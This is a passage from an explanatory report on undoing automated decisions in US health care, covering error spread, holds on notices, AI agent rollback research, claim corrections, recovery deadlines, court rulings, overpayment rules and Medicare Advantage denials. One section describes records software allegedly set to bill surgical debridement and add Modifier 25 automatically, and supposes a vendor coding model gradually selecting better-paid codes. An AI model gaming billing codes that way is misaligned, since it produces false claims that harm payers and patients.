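An agreement can also enlarge a sphere. If a plan and a hospital agree that neither will act on a ruling before noon the next day, the plan can revoke the ruling until then, even if the hospital has already read it. So releasing the ruling matters less, but only if the hospital's staff know about the agreement and keep to it.

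### How one wrong output spreads

The notice to the woman with the broken hip could have resulted from one sentence in her therapist's notes. The therapist may have written that she climbed stairs without help before the fall, and the facility's software may have left out "before the fall" when it summarised the week's notes. The summary would then read as if she could climb stairs without help now.

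1. The summary, now in her record, describes a patient who climbs stairs without help.
2. A member of staff attaches it to a request for two more weeks of coverage.
3. The plan's software predicts from it that she needs no more days. A reviewer, who has the summary but not the therapist's note, ends coverage on Friday.
4. The facility discharges her and promises the bed to someone else.
5. A home-care agency reads the discharge papers and books one visit a week instead of three.
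6. A year later she needs care again. The plan's software finds that she went home early last time and predicts another short stay.

If the therapist now corrects the mistake in the summary, only the first step changes. The plan, the facility and the agency have each made their own decision and stored it on their own computers. By the sixth step the error is also hard to recognise, because the record that she went home early is true and would pass a check for accuracy.

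The number of people affected can grow quickly. If everyone who uses an output passes something based on it to three others, there are three new recipients after one step, 27 after three and 243 after five. Real chains overlap and die out, so this is only an illustration. Davies and Bjork proposed a ledger that would keep every past value of a record and the chain of transactions that depended on it, so that a correction could reach each of them. According to Gray, most people who looked at the idea were discouraged by the bookkeeping and the poor performance they expected from it, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

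Computers are far cheaper now, but extra storage does not solve a problem that summaries create. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents that carry stored information from one task to the next. It cites Kwon's finding that a memory which keeps an outdated conclusion but drops its source is worse than an empty one, because the agent remains confident and nothing can correct it. For example, if the summary of the therapist's note had linked to the original sentence, the plan's reviewer could have checked it in a minute.

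When a source turns out to be wrong, another system in the survey first withdraws everything derived from it, then republishes only the items that pass a fresh check. This prevents people from using the old conclusions during the repair. The method requires a complete record of what came from what, which is available inside one well-designed system but hardly ever across a hospital, a health plan and a home-care agency.

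Simple totals are an exception, because they can be corrected even after later changes. If a plan wrongly adds five days to a patient's count towards Medicare's 100-day limit and later adds ten real ones, it can subtract five at any time and get the right total. Gray described a database product that used this property, and said nobody knew how far the trick would generalise. It probably does not generalise far in health care, since correcting the total does not give the patient a bed that someone refused her because she had reached 100 days.

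### A model of reliance

A simple model helps to show how much time a sender has. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly cancels 1,000 prescriptions and sends the cancellations to pharmacies. A pharmacy acts on a cancellation when it removes the prescription and the patient goes without her medicine. Assume that this happens at a constant rate r among the patients still unaffected. After T hours the unaffected share is exp(−rT), so the share whose pharmacies have acted is

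1 − exp(−rT).

Take r = 0.1 an hour, which means that roughly a tenth of the remaining patients lose their medicine every hour and half have lost it within seven hours. If the hospital finds the error after 24 hours, the share is 1 − exp(−2.4), or about 91%, so 909 patients have gone without. Now suppose that the hospital holds every cancellation for h hours before sending it. If it finds the error during the hold, no pharmacy has acted. If T is longer than h, the share is

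1 − exp(−r(T − h)).

With a hold of 12 hours, this comes to 1 − exp(−1.2), or about 70% (699 patients). The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how pharmacies behave.

The hold delays every cancellation notice by half a day but protects only 210 of the 1,000 patients, because most pharmacies act soon after a notice arrives and the remaining half day gives them enough time. The last hours of a hold protect far more patients than the first. Lengthening it from nothing to one hour protects about 10 more patients, while lengthening it from 23 hours to 24 protects about 95 more. To keep the share of cancellations that pharmacies act on below 10%, the hospital would need a hold of almost 23 hours.

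The model assumes that all 1,000 cancellations are ready at once, that patients lose their medicine independently and at the same steady rate day and night, and that a correction reaches everyone as soon as the hospital finds the error. In practice, pharmacies close and patients have different amounts of medicine left. A woman with a month's tablets at home may not notice the cancellation for weeks, whereas a man who took his last tablet this morning will go to the pharmacy by evening. He would go soon after the cancellation was released, whether or not it had been held first, so a hold that ends before the hospital finds the error gives the least protection to patients with the least medicine left.

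The model also assumes that the hospital would find the error at the same hour whether or not the notices had gone out, because T runs from the decision. That is reasonable if the hospital's own staff are checking. But if the hospital learns of the error only when patients complain, the time to discovery runs from the release of the notices. A 12-hour hold then moves the discovery from hour 24 to hour 36, and 909 patients still go without, so a hold without any checking helps no one.

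### Ways to postpone or limit reliance

Applying the same assumptions to other precautions gives the following results.

| Precaution | Patients beyond recall when the hospital finds the error | Cost when the cancellations are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 909 | None |
| Hold every notice for 12 hours | 699 | Everyone waits 12 hours |
| Find the error after 12 hours instead of 24 | 699 | More checking |
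| Mark notices provisional, if this halves r | 699 | Pharmacies hesitate |
| Let pharmacies reverse the change for 12 hours after acting | 699 | Pharmacies keep the medicine aside |
| Release notices evenly over 24 hours | 621 | The average wait is 12 hours |
| Release 100, and the other 900 after 24 hours | 91 | 900 wait a day |

Four of these precautions each halve the product of rate and time, but they have quite different drawbacks. Faster checking is the most attractive because it doesn't delay any correct decisions. It is also the hardest to arrange, since hospitals that know how to find their errors in half the time presumably already do so.

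Releasing notices in small batches does best in the table, but it works only if the first batch exposes the fault. If 5% of cancellations are wrong, a batch of 100 will contain at least one error 99% of the time. If one in a thousand is wrong, it will do so only about 10% of the time, and somebody must still notice the error. Batches therefore help with a rule that is often wrong but do little about a rare mistake. The patients in the first batch also bear the risk for everyone else. To limit the harm, a hospital could start with people who have spare medicine at home, but they are also the least likely to notice an error.

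A provisional label works by making recipients slower to act. A nursing facility provisionally notified that coverage will end might wait before promising the bed to someone else. The label is less useful on an approval, because a facility may refuse to admit a patient if the plan can withdraw its promise to pay. If a plan marks every notice provisional to protect itself, recipients will soon start ignoring the label.

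A cancellation window lets the recipient act at once and still change her mind for a time at little or no cost. For example, an ambulance company might allow free cancellation until an hour before the journey. This works well for bookings and many payments, but cancelling cannot reverse what happens to a patient's body in the meantime. The figure of 699 in the table is based on the assumption that a patient who gets her medicine back within 12 hours has lost nothing, which is true for many drugs but can be badly wrong for insulin.

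A list of recipients cannot reduce the number of patients who have already missed a dose, 909, but it lets the sender reach everyone who needs the correction. Without a correction, about 63 of the 91 unaffected patients would lose their medicine in the following 12 hours. Most of the 909 also stand to benefit, since missing one dose is usually less harmful than missing ten. Gray wanted users, and not only the software, to be able to see what a transaction had done and how to compensate for it. In health care, the list should include anyone the direct recipients passed the decision on to, such as the home-care agency that never heard from the plan. The sender has to compile the list while sending the notices, because reconstructing it later means asking every recipient to search their files.

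An agent also needs a check just before it sends an action. The interface that Yang and colleagues built gives each revision of the instructions a new number and discards any unsent action prepared under an earlier revision. They note that this does not affect actions already sent.

### When the delay does the harm

Most decisions are right, and holding those back can harm patients. If a doctor cancels a prescription because it would interact dangerously with a new drug, a 12-hour hold on the cancellation leaves the patient free to collect the old drug and take it.

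The model can be extended to weigh the two. Let p be the share of cancellations that are wrong, W the average harm when a pharmacy acts on a wrong one, and D the average harm from holding a right one for 12 hours. The hold lowers the share of wrong cancellations that take effect by 21 percentage points, so it does more good than harm if

0.21 × p × W > (1 − p) × D.

If 1% of cancellations are wrong, W must be about 470 times D to justify holding every cancellation. If 10% are wrong, W needs to be only 43 times D. Holding every cancellation is therefore hard to justify unless the software is often wrong or the delay is almost harmless.

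The reason for a cancellation is a better guide to whether to hold it than the drug involved. Holding only the cancellations of dangerous drugs helps little, because the same drug can be dangerous to stop or to continue. Wrongly stopping a drug that prevents blood clots can lead to a stroke, but continuing it in a patient who has started to bleed can kill her. If the software cancelled a prescription because it looked like a duplicate, a few hours' delay will seldom matter. If it did so because of bleeding or an allergy, the pharmacy should know immediately, and the hospital should check the decision afterwards.

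Holding a notice that ends coverage lets the patient's therapy continue while the plan pays for a few more days. A patient waiting in hospital for a first approval has not started the care she needs approved, so a hold only prolongs her wait, as does a queue for a human reviewer. This favours holding notices that end coverage and releasing approvals without delay, though a wrong approval can also do harm if it sends a patient to a facility that cannot look after her.

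### What agents can take back

These precautions matter more for AI agents, because few of them have any means of recovery. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works, most from 2023 to 2026, by which stages of handling stored information they covered. Of these, 269 cover retrieving information, 200 cover writing it, and only 27 offer any kind of rollback, the rarest of the ten stages.

The figure of 27 combines three abilities: restoring the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last of these the rarest, but they did not count it separately. The figure is also approximate, because when two people independently coded a sample of the works, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked for rollback. Still, the next rarest stage, forgetting, has 66, more than twice as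 many. Ding and colleagues also searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so a poorly targeted search is unlikely to explain the low count.

None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has become corrupted, or what resources it takes. AppWorld and τ-bench, two agent tests that the survey discusses, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. A developer would therefore not raise an agent's score on either test by making it better at recovery.

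A hospital's supplier may have built a recovery system without publishing it, and a survey of research could miss it. But the public documentation of deployed assistants such as ChatGPT describes controls that let users view and delete stored memories and rarely include a way to reverse an outside action that a memory influenced.

Rollback can cause new errors, as Zheng and colleagues show in work that the survey describes. Suppose an agent books an ambulance, and its operator then restores the agent to a saved state from before the booking. The agent then books again. Gray's numbered instructions would let a system discard an exact repeat, but a language model tends to write a slightly different request each time, so the ambulance company may treat the second one as new. The remedy is to keep a record of irreversible effects that survives the restoration, and to reuse the recorded result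 instead of sending the request again. This is a new form of the output commit problem, and the operator must deal with it before the agent sends the first booking.

Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that recovery improves when designers plan for it. In tests with simulated applications, their system restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that called for it. Two ordinary agents using the same language model succeeded in none of three trials and none of five, because neither had a restore command. These samples are very small, and the tests covered only reversible changes. For irreversible ones, the interface warns the user before a rollback which effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

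### Apology

When nobody can reverse an action, the sender can still correct its own records and apologise. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Lindsay suggests that the compensation for Gray's example of a fired missile might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". It is a joke, but both steps are useful. Correcting the records keeps the next decision from relying on false information, and the apology reaches people outside, whose records and plans the sender cannot change.

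An apology is most useful while people are still relying on the error. A week after a health plan wrongly notifies a family that coverage has ended, a daughter may be sleeping on her mother's sofa and paying a private nurse. If the plan tells her that the notice was wrong, that coverage has resumed and that a facility has a bed, she can stop doing both. If it says only that it regrets any inconvenience, she will probably continue. The law sometimes requires a sender to notify recipients of a correction, but a notice can comply and still leave its reader unsure what to do.

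Software can draft such a message but may not be able to find a remedy to include. Gray proposed that software with no other remedy could ask a person to step in, with a message such as "Help, I can't handle this". In a hospital or a health plan, that person needs the list of recipients, a telephone and the authority to offer something. If the mother has already fallen, the caller can't prevent the fall but can explain that the plan was mistaken and that the daughter was not at fault for believing it.

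## Payments: what can be taken back

Money is easier to restore than most things an automated decision affects, because any dollar can replace another. A payer that overpaid can ask for the excess back or deduct it from a later payment, and a provider that still has the money loses little by returning it. Repayment gets harder once the provider has spent the money on wages, or once someone else has paid a share calculated from the same mistake.

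### Correcting one claim

American providers send most claims in an electronic format called the 837. Payers answer with a remittance, a statement of what they paid and why, in a format called the 835. X12, a standards organisation, maintains both formats.

Suppose a 58-year-old man has a knee operation. He is insured through his own job and also through his wife's. The hospital's billing software chooses the code for a more complex operation than the surgeon performed. His insurer allows $2,000 for that code and pays 80%, leaving $400. The hospital bills his wife's insurer for the $400 and attaches the figures from his insurer's payment notice. Her insurer pays $300, and he pays the remaining $100. His insurer would have allowed only $1,200 for the correct code, split in the same proportions.

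| Who pays | Wrong code | Right code | To be returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| His insurer | $1,600 | $960 | $640 |
| His wife's insurer | $300 | $180 | $120 |
| The patient | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Total | $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 |

To correct its claim, the hospital has to send another one. Every claim in the 837 format has a frequency code: 1 for an original, 7 for a replacement and 8 for a void. Here the hospital uses 7 and quotes the insurer's number for the original claim so that the insurer can match the two. A replacement supersedes the whole claim, so the hospital must list every service again, including those it billed correctly. If it leaves out an X-ray, it withdraws that charge. Code 8 cancels a claim without replacing it, which is right if the hospital billed for the wrong patient. If the hospital mistakenly sends its correction as an original, the insurer may reject it as a duplicate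 or pay both.

The insurer's next remittance has two entries for the knee. One has status code 22, for the reversal of a previous payment, and repeats the old entry with the signs changed, for minus $1,600. The other lists the corrected claim as if it were new, for plus $960. The old payment stays on record, and the two new entries total minus $640. If the insurer owes the hospital $10,000 for other patients that week, it sends $9,360. Recovering an earlier payment by deducting it from later ones is called recoupment. If the insurer owes only $500, it sends nothing and carries the remaining $140 forward.

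The deduction comes out of money for other patients' care, so the hospital has to record it against the knee operation. Otherwise, the other patients' accounts will look underpaid, and the hospital may bill those patients for money they do not owe.

None of this reaches the wife's insurer, which paid $300 based on a $400 balance that should have been $240. The hospital has to send that insurer a replacement claim too, with the new figures. The hospital also owes the patient $40, and someone has to notice the debt and send the money.

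The correction can also affect later claims. Suppose the original $400 brought the man to his plan's annual limit on what a patient pays, after which his care was free. With only $240 counted, he is $160 short of the limit, and his insurer could ask him for up to $160 towards physiotherapy it had told him would be free.

In this example, everyone agrees on the right answer. The hospital fares worse if his insurer decides 18 months later that it should not have covered the operation at all and takes back the full $1,600. His wife's insurer might owe most of the bill, but insurers set deadlines for new claims, often a year or less, and the hospital may have missed the deadline. If so, it must absorb the loss or try to collect from a patient who thought he had paid.

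### How long a payment stays open

A payer that notices a mistake within days may be able to reverse the payment through the bank. The rules of Nacha, which governs the main American network for electronic bank transfers, give the sender five banking days after settlement to reverse an erroneous payment. They allow reversals for errors such as a duplicate payment, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient, but not for a change of mind about coverage.

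After that, the payer needs a reopening, which means formally revisiting a decision it had already made final. In traditional Medicare, the contractors that process claims may reopen a decision within one year for any reason, within four years for good cause, and at any time if there is reliable evidence that someone obtained the decision by fraud or "similar fault" (42 CFR 405.980). Good cause means, roughly, new and material evidence that was not available at the time, or an error that is obvious from the original evidence.

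Medicare Advantage plans work to the same limits, according to *UM 013 Revisions and Reopening Determinations for MA*, an internal policy of one organisation, Canopy Health. The policy also allows a decision that went against the patient or provider to be reopened at any time to correct a clerical error, but it has no matching exception after four years for an error that favoured them.

State law limits how long many private insurers have to take back money they paid a provider. New York has long given them 24 months from payment to start, with an exception for suspected fraud, and Texas has long given them 180 days to send the provider a notice. These limits generally do not bind employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

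The differences matter a great deal when software repeats an error. If a payer's system overpays 50 claims a week by $640 each and nobody notices for three years, it will have overpaid 7,800 claims by a total of about $5.0 million.

| Route | Time limit | Amount within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reversal | 5 banking days | $32,000 |
| Texas insurer | 180 days | $0.8 million |
| Medicare, any reason | 1 year | $1.7 million |
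| New York insurer | 24 months | $3.3 million |
| Medicare, good cause | 4 years | All of it, if the error was obvious |
| Medicare, fraud | None | Nothing, since the providers did not cheat |

Payers therefore have a strong reason to check their own payments early. Short time limits on recovery let providers treat older income as theirs, but they also leave more of the loss with the payer, and eventually with the people who pay its premiums.

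### Approvals that a plan must honour

A provider that asked for approval first has more protection. Suppose the plan approved the nursing facility stay for the woman with the broken hip, and she spent three weeks there. An auditor at the plan then concludes from her file that she could have managed at home. Under the general limits alone, the plan could reopen its decision within a year for any reason, refuse to cover the stay and take back the payment.

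Under federal rules, a Medicare Advantage plan that has approved a service in advance "may not deny coverage later on the basis of lack of medical necessity" (42 CFR 422.138, *Prior authorization*). It may reopen the approval only for good cause or on reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. In effect, the plan loses the one-year period in which it could otherwise reopen the decision for any reason. An auditor's second opinion on the same facts is not enough to reopen the approval.

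The rule applies whether a doctor or software gave the approval. This makes automatic approvals like those CVS tested riskier, because a plan usually cannot recover the cost of a wrong approval by having a person review the file afterwards.

In April 2025, CMS extended the protection to approvals that a plan gives during care and tightened the conditions for reopening an approved hospital admission. A doctor has to decide whether to admit a patient before anyone knows how the illness will develop. If a man admitted with chest pain recovers overnight, the plan may argue that he never needed admission and that the hospital should accept the lower rate for outpatient observation. CMS's proposal ruled out that argument by stating that clinical information the plan obtained after its approval "cannot be used as new and material evidence" to reopen an admission, as quoted by HFMA, an association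 of health care finance managers.

This seems fair to hospitals, which have to decide whether to admit a patient before later test results are available. Plans reasonably worry about requests that leave out something important without amounting to fraud. If plans cannot correct approvals of such requests later, they may send more requests to a reviewer first, which would slow down approvals for patients who plainly need care.

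The protection does not settle how much the plan must pay, so a plan can accept that the woman needed her stay and still dispute the facility's billing code. It also does not help a provider whose request the plan refused before care began.

### Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment

When no approval or time limit settles the matter, courts have had to decide whether an innocent provider can keep money a payer should not have sent.

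The U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) involved a non-profit home-care agency. A federal jobs programme was paying some of its employees' wages, and the agency asked whether it could also claim those wages from Medicare as a cost. It put the question to Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare payments for the government. The Medicare manager at Travelers said yes, and Travelers repeated this several times, always orally. Travelers should have referred the question to the government, but it didn't do so until 1977, and the government said no. By then the agency had been overpaid $71,480 and had spent it. It had also grown from about 4,000 home visits in 1974 to more than 81,000 over the next three years.

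The agency invoked estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer from the reversal. The justices unanimously ruled against the agency, holding that it had not shown the right kind of harm because it stood to lose only money it should never have had. To succeed, it would have had to prove that repayment would leave it significantly worse off than if it had never received the money. Restoration uses the same baseline, and without the error the agency would presumably have stayed smaller.

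The justices also thought the agency's reliance unreasonable, and quoted Justice Holmes's maxim that men "must turn square corners when they deal with the Government." The agency knew that Travelers could only relay questions of policy, yet it accepted an oral answer to a doubtful question about public money.

The argument about harm is the less convincing of the two. Once an agency has hired nurses and signed leases, repaying the money it spent on them does not restore its former position. The Court accepted that the agency would have to cut its services and might go bankrupt, but nobody had shown that it would end up providing less care than before the error. A provider with stronger evidence of this might do better, though it would still have to show that its reliance was reasonable. The Court also left open whether anyone can ever win an estoppel claim against the government.

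A review board barred recovery of a small sum from the agency, $7,694 for 1975, because Travelers had not given written notice within the three years then allowed for reopening that year's accounts.

In *City of Hope Nat. Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital. City of Hope had treated Dominic Constanti for cancer, and his insurer, Western Life, paid the hospital directly. Western Life later decided that the treatment was experimental, which his policy did not cover, and asked for its money back.

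The court began with the general rule that someone who pays by mistake can recover the money unless the recipient has materially changed its position in reliance on it. The rule has an exception for an innocent creditor, who was owed the money by a third person, did not mislead the payer and did not know about the mistake. City of Hope qualified because Constanti owed it for his treatment. The judges summarised the rule as "if it's your mistake, you get to pay for it", unless the recipient misled the payer or knew it was not owed the money.

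They followed courts in Nebraska, Texas and Mississippi. The Nebraska judges had given the fullest reason in 1974, saying that an insurer knows its own policy and can check it, while a hospital would otherwise face a possible refund on every payment until the legal deadline for seeking one had passed. To be safe, the hospital would have to make patients collect from their insurers and then pay the hospital themselves. The argument is stronger now that insurers' software can compare a claim with the policy before paying, while the hospital usually sees only the result.

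The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Constanti owed City of Hope money, whereas nobody owed Community Health Services a second payment for the same wages. If City of Hope had returned the money, it could have billed him, so the ruling probably protected a cancer patient as well as the hospital. Because the exception depends on a debt, it covers only the amount owed. In the Nebraska case, the hospital refunded part of the overpayment and kept only the $1,959.17 that the patient owed.

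*Heckler* applies when the federal government tries to recover Medicare money from a provider that says it relied on official advice. *City of Hope* is a California ruling about a private insurer, and it applies unless a contract between the insurer and the hospital says otherwise. Many in-network hospitals have signed contracts that allow recoupment, so they will find it hard to invoke the exception. Under another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, even Medicare may not recover an incorrect payment if the patient was without fault and recovery would defeat the purpose of the programme or be "against equity and good conscience".

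The hospital in the knee example could not use *City of Hope* to keep the extra $640. Its claim described an operation that the surgeon did not perform, so the hospital misled the insurer, even if innocently, and the patient never owed the higher price. If the insurer's software had misread a correct claim and paid for an excluded operation, the hospital would have a much better case.

### Recoupment before a hearing

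A provider with a good case may still run out of money before anyone hears it. Family Rehabilitation, a home-care agency in Texas with about 280 patients, received up to 94% of its revenue from Medicare. In 2016 a government contractor examined 43 of its claims and found that it had overbilled on 93% of them, mostly because of faulty paperwork. The contractor then applied that rate to the agency's other claims and arrived at a total of $7,885,803, as the Fifth Circuit's *Family Rehabilitation, Inc. v. Azar* (2018) recounts. (The Fifth Circuit is the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.)

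This method, extrapolation, makes each sampled claim very expensive. Ninety-three per cent of 43 is 40 claims, and if they were all of similar value, each added nearly $200,000 to the demand. A reviewer who misread a single signature could have cost the agency that amount, and software that misread the same kind of form every time could have produced most of the total.

Medicare allows four levels of appeal before a provider ordinarily goes to court. The first two are reviews on paper, and the third is a hearing before an administrative law judge, with witnesses and cross-examination. Medicare may start recoupment after the second level. Family Rehabilitation had completed that level, with its debt reduced to about $7.6 million. By law, it should have had a ruling from the judge within 90 days, but the backlog at the time meant a wait of three to five years. The provider earned about $6 million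 a year and said that recoupment would cut its revenue by about 91% and force it to close long before the hearing.

In 2018 the Fifth Circuit let the agency ask a court to halt recoupment until the hearing. The judges accepted that later repayment could not make up for the threat of closure and disruption to patients. They did not decide whether the agency owed the money. A district court in Texas then temporarily stopped recoupment, and later made the order permanent. Foley & Lardner's *CMS Recoupment Efforts Stopped by Court While Overpayment Appeals Are Pending* welcomed the temporary order as relief for providers in the same position.

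The Fifth Circuit later reversed the permanent order in *Family Rehabilitation, Inc. v. Becerra* (2021). The disputes were about documents, such as missing signatures and certificates that patients were housebound. The judges thought two paper reviews were enough to settle them, since cross-examining a witness would not produce a missing form. The agency could also skip the delayed hearing and go to the fourth level or on to a federal court. The Fifth Circuit cited this ruling a month later in a similar case, *Med-Cert Home Care, LLC v. Becerra* (2021).

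The court's reasoning is sound for missing signatures. It is less clear how that reasoning would apply to a dispute about a doctor's judgement, or about how a contractor's software had interpreted a nurse's notes, because questioning a witness might change the result. Still, providers in those three states should assume that Medicare can start deducting after the second level of appeal. If a provider wins later, Medicare repays the money. A large hospital then recovers almost completely, but a small agency may already have dismissed its nurses and sent its patients elsewhere.

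The law allows a repayment plan for hardship, though Family Rehabilitation said it could not arrange a workable one. Postponing recoupment for everyone would also be risky, because a provider that really was overpaid could spend the money or close before Medicare recovered any of it.

### When a provider finds its own error

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* requires providers to report and return overpayments from traditional Medicare without being asked, normally within 60 days of identifying them. The duty covers any overpayment that a provider identifies within six years of receiving it. Medicare's own contractors have only four years to reopen a claim for good cause, so a hospital that finds an honest mistake in the fifth year must return money that a contractor could no longer recover by reopening the claim.

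If the provider keeps the money past the deadline, it can be liable under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating the government, even if an innocent software error caused the overpayment. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim.

In New York, as in the knee example, a second payer relied on the first. The insurer Healthfirst was supposed to put a code on its remittances indicating that hospitals should not bill Medicaid or anyone else for the same care, but a software fault left it out. Starting in January 2009, Continuum, which ran the hospitals, billed Medicaid for Healthfirst's patients, and the state paid, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary. State auditors began asking questions in September 2010. That December, the billing software's vendor supplied a patch meant to stop new wrong claims, but it could not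 recover what Medicaid had already paid.

Continuum asked an employee, Robert Kane, to find the affected claims. In February 2011 he sent managers a list of about 900, and Continuum dismissed him four days later. About half the claims on his list turned out to be overpayments, according to a summary of the Southern District of New York's *Kane v. Healthfirst, Inc* (2015). Relias Media's *New York Hospital Group Reaches $2.95 million Settlement* reports that the list came to more than $1 million and that the government alleged Continuum took nearly two years to finish repaying. The judge let the case go ahead even though Kane's list had not separated the overpayments from the correct payments. Continuum and three hospitals settled in August 2016 for $2.95 million.

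CMS changed the Medicare rule on when a provider has identified an overpayment, effective 1 January 2025. Before that, a provider had identified an overpayment once it knew about it or should have found it through "reasonable diligence". Critics had argued in court that this standard punished providers for carelessness under a law meant for worse conduct, and CMS revised the definition in response, as Holland & Knight's *Final Medicare Overpayment Rules a Mixed Bag for Providers* (2024) explains. A provider now identifies an overpayment when it "knowingly" receives or keeps one. In the False Claims Act, that word covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

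The other change gives providers time to look for related errors. Suppose a hospital confirms on 1 March that its software has overbilled for one patient. If that is the only error, the hospital must repay within 60 days, by 30 April, even if it has not yet calculated the exact amount, according to Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Overpayments*. If it promptly investigates in good faith whether the software made the same mistake elsewhere, the 60-day period pauses until the investigation ends or 28 August, 180 days after the discovery, whichever comes first. The hospital then has the rest of its 60 days to repay, which gives it until late October at the latest. It may estimate the total from a statistical sample if it explains its method.

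The extra time suits software errors, which tend to affect many claims in the same way. Kane took months to compile his list, and a hospital that had to repay within 60 days might refund the first few claims and miss the rest. The new definition is harder to defend. A hospital that never checks its billing software may honestly know nothing about its errors for years, and carelessness alone no longer starts the repayment period. Ignoring a warning from an auditor or an employee probably would, since that looks a lot like reckless disregard. Continuum had both kinds of warning, so it would probably have been in trouble under the new rule too.

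### Software that chooses the billing code

A more serious charge is that a provider designed its software to overbill. In April 2025 the US government sued Vohra Wound Physicians, whose doctors treat wounds in nursing homes across the country. Much of their work is debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound. Medicare pays more when a doctor cuts the tissue away surgically than when the doctor uses a simpler method. The government alleged that Vohra had programmed its records software to bill for surgery regardless of the method used, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files False Claims Act Complaint Against Vohra Wound Physicians Management*.

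The software also allegedly added a billing code, Modifier 25, automatically. Medicare's payment for surgical debridement already includes an examination. A doctor can charge for another examination on the same day only if it was significant and separate from the procedure, and uses Modifier 25 to certify that it was. If software adds the code to every claim, the claims include that certification even though no one has considered whether it is true.

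Vohra replied that Medicare's distinction between the types of debridement was ambiguous and that its doctors had used their own judgement, as Becker's ASC Review's *Physician group, owner face false claims allegations* reports. It also said it had cooperated since receiving a subpoena in 2018. The government alleged that the software's pre-programmed features restricted doctors' clinical decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026). In November 2025 Vohra and its owner agreed to pay $45 million to settle the case, without any finding of liability.

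The False Claims Act requires that a person or company acted knowingly, so the government pointed to the people who allegedly programmed the system, trained the doctors and set revenue targets, rather than to the software. But when a hospital buys a coding tool from a vendor, the tool's model may gradually learn to select better-paid codes more often without anyone intending it, and the first wrong claims may not be false claims in the legal sense. Once the hospital's staff know of the pattern, the hospital could be liable under the same law if it keeps using the tool or keeps the money. Saying that the software chose the code would not help, because the hospital submitted the claim.

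Vohra must also follow a five-year integrity agreement with the federal health department's inspector general, under which an independent organisation will review its claims and information systems (Justice Department, *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*). Reviewing the systems matters because a reviewer who checked only claims could find the same error every year without finding its cause.

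Patients in traditional Medicare usually owe 20% of the approved price of a doctor's services, unless other insurance pays it. If the government's allegations were true, some nursing home residents or their other insurers paid too much as well. The Justice Department announced no refunds for them.

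## Care and coverage refused or stopped

A late approval may not help a patient much, because her condition can worsen while she waits. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes a plan that refused a $365 MRI to a patient whose hand was still weak and painful five months after a fall. The plan required an X-ray first. Physicians who reviewed the file for the inspector general noted that an X-ray might not show the injury, and that muscles and ligaments could retract during the delay. The plan reversed its denial on appeal, but the MRI could not undo any retraction that had already occurred.

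How much a patient loses from a delay depends on the type of care. Someone whose cataract operation is two months late sees badly during that time and then has much the same operation. Someone with a broken hip needs therapy while her muscles are weakening, and the same sessions two months later may achieve less.

### How often plans overturn their refusals

The most detailed figures on nursing facility care come from a June 2026 report by the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG), which reviewed decisions made in June 2024. The review covered 19 Medicare Advantage organisations with 29.3 million enrollees, according to PALTmed. These organisations denied 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the plans overturned 95% of those appealed. A companion review covered two more intensive kinds of care, provided by inpatient rehabilitation facilities,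 which often treat people after strokes, and long-term care hospitals, which take patients with several serious conditions. KFF sets out the results of both reviews.

| Requested care | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Overturned, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
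| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Appeals for nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as appeals for the other two services, yet the plans overturned a fairly similar share of all their denials for each service. People may appeal their strongest cases first, which would give a service with few appeals a high success rate, but three services with very different patients are too few to establish that.

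The contractor naviHealth denied 14% of the nursing facility requests it processed, compared with 11% for plans that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, plans overturned 97% of them. If patients appealed other denials about as often, plans must have overturned about 92% of those appealed, so naviHealth's algorithm cannot explain the high overturn rate. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, nevertheless treats the 97% figure as evidence against the algorithm.

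Organisations denied between 0.4% and 23% of requests. For-profit plans denied 13% and non-profit plans 8%. Plans denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. (The trade association AHCA/NCAL mistakenly reported 40% as the rate for all requests.) Some plans told the inspector general that nursing home residents could have nursing visits or outpatient therapy where they lived instead, or were too impaired for daily therapy.

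Fierce Healthcare's *OIG* reports two replies from the insurers' representatives. The Better Medicare Alliance said the data was out of date because plans had since dropped more than 15% of their prior authorisation requirements in Medicare Advantage. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, pointed to wide variation in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. This variation may be a good reason to examine requests closely, but it does not explain why plans approved nearly all of the same requests when someone complained.

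KFF's figures for 2025 cover all medical services except prescription drugs. Large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance. Rates differed widely between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, Centene overturned more than 90% and Kaiser Permanente 40%. These rates apply only to standard requests, because most insurers did not publish their results for urgent ones. The figures also omit the number of appeals, so a high rate could be based on only a few cases.

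### The refusals nobody appeals

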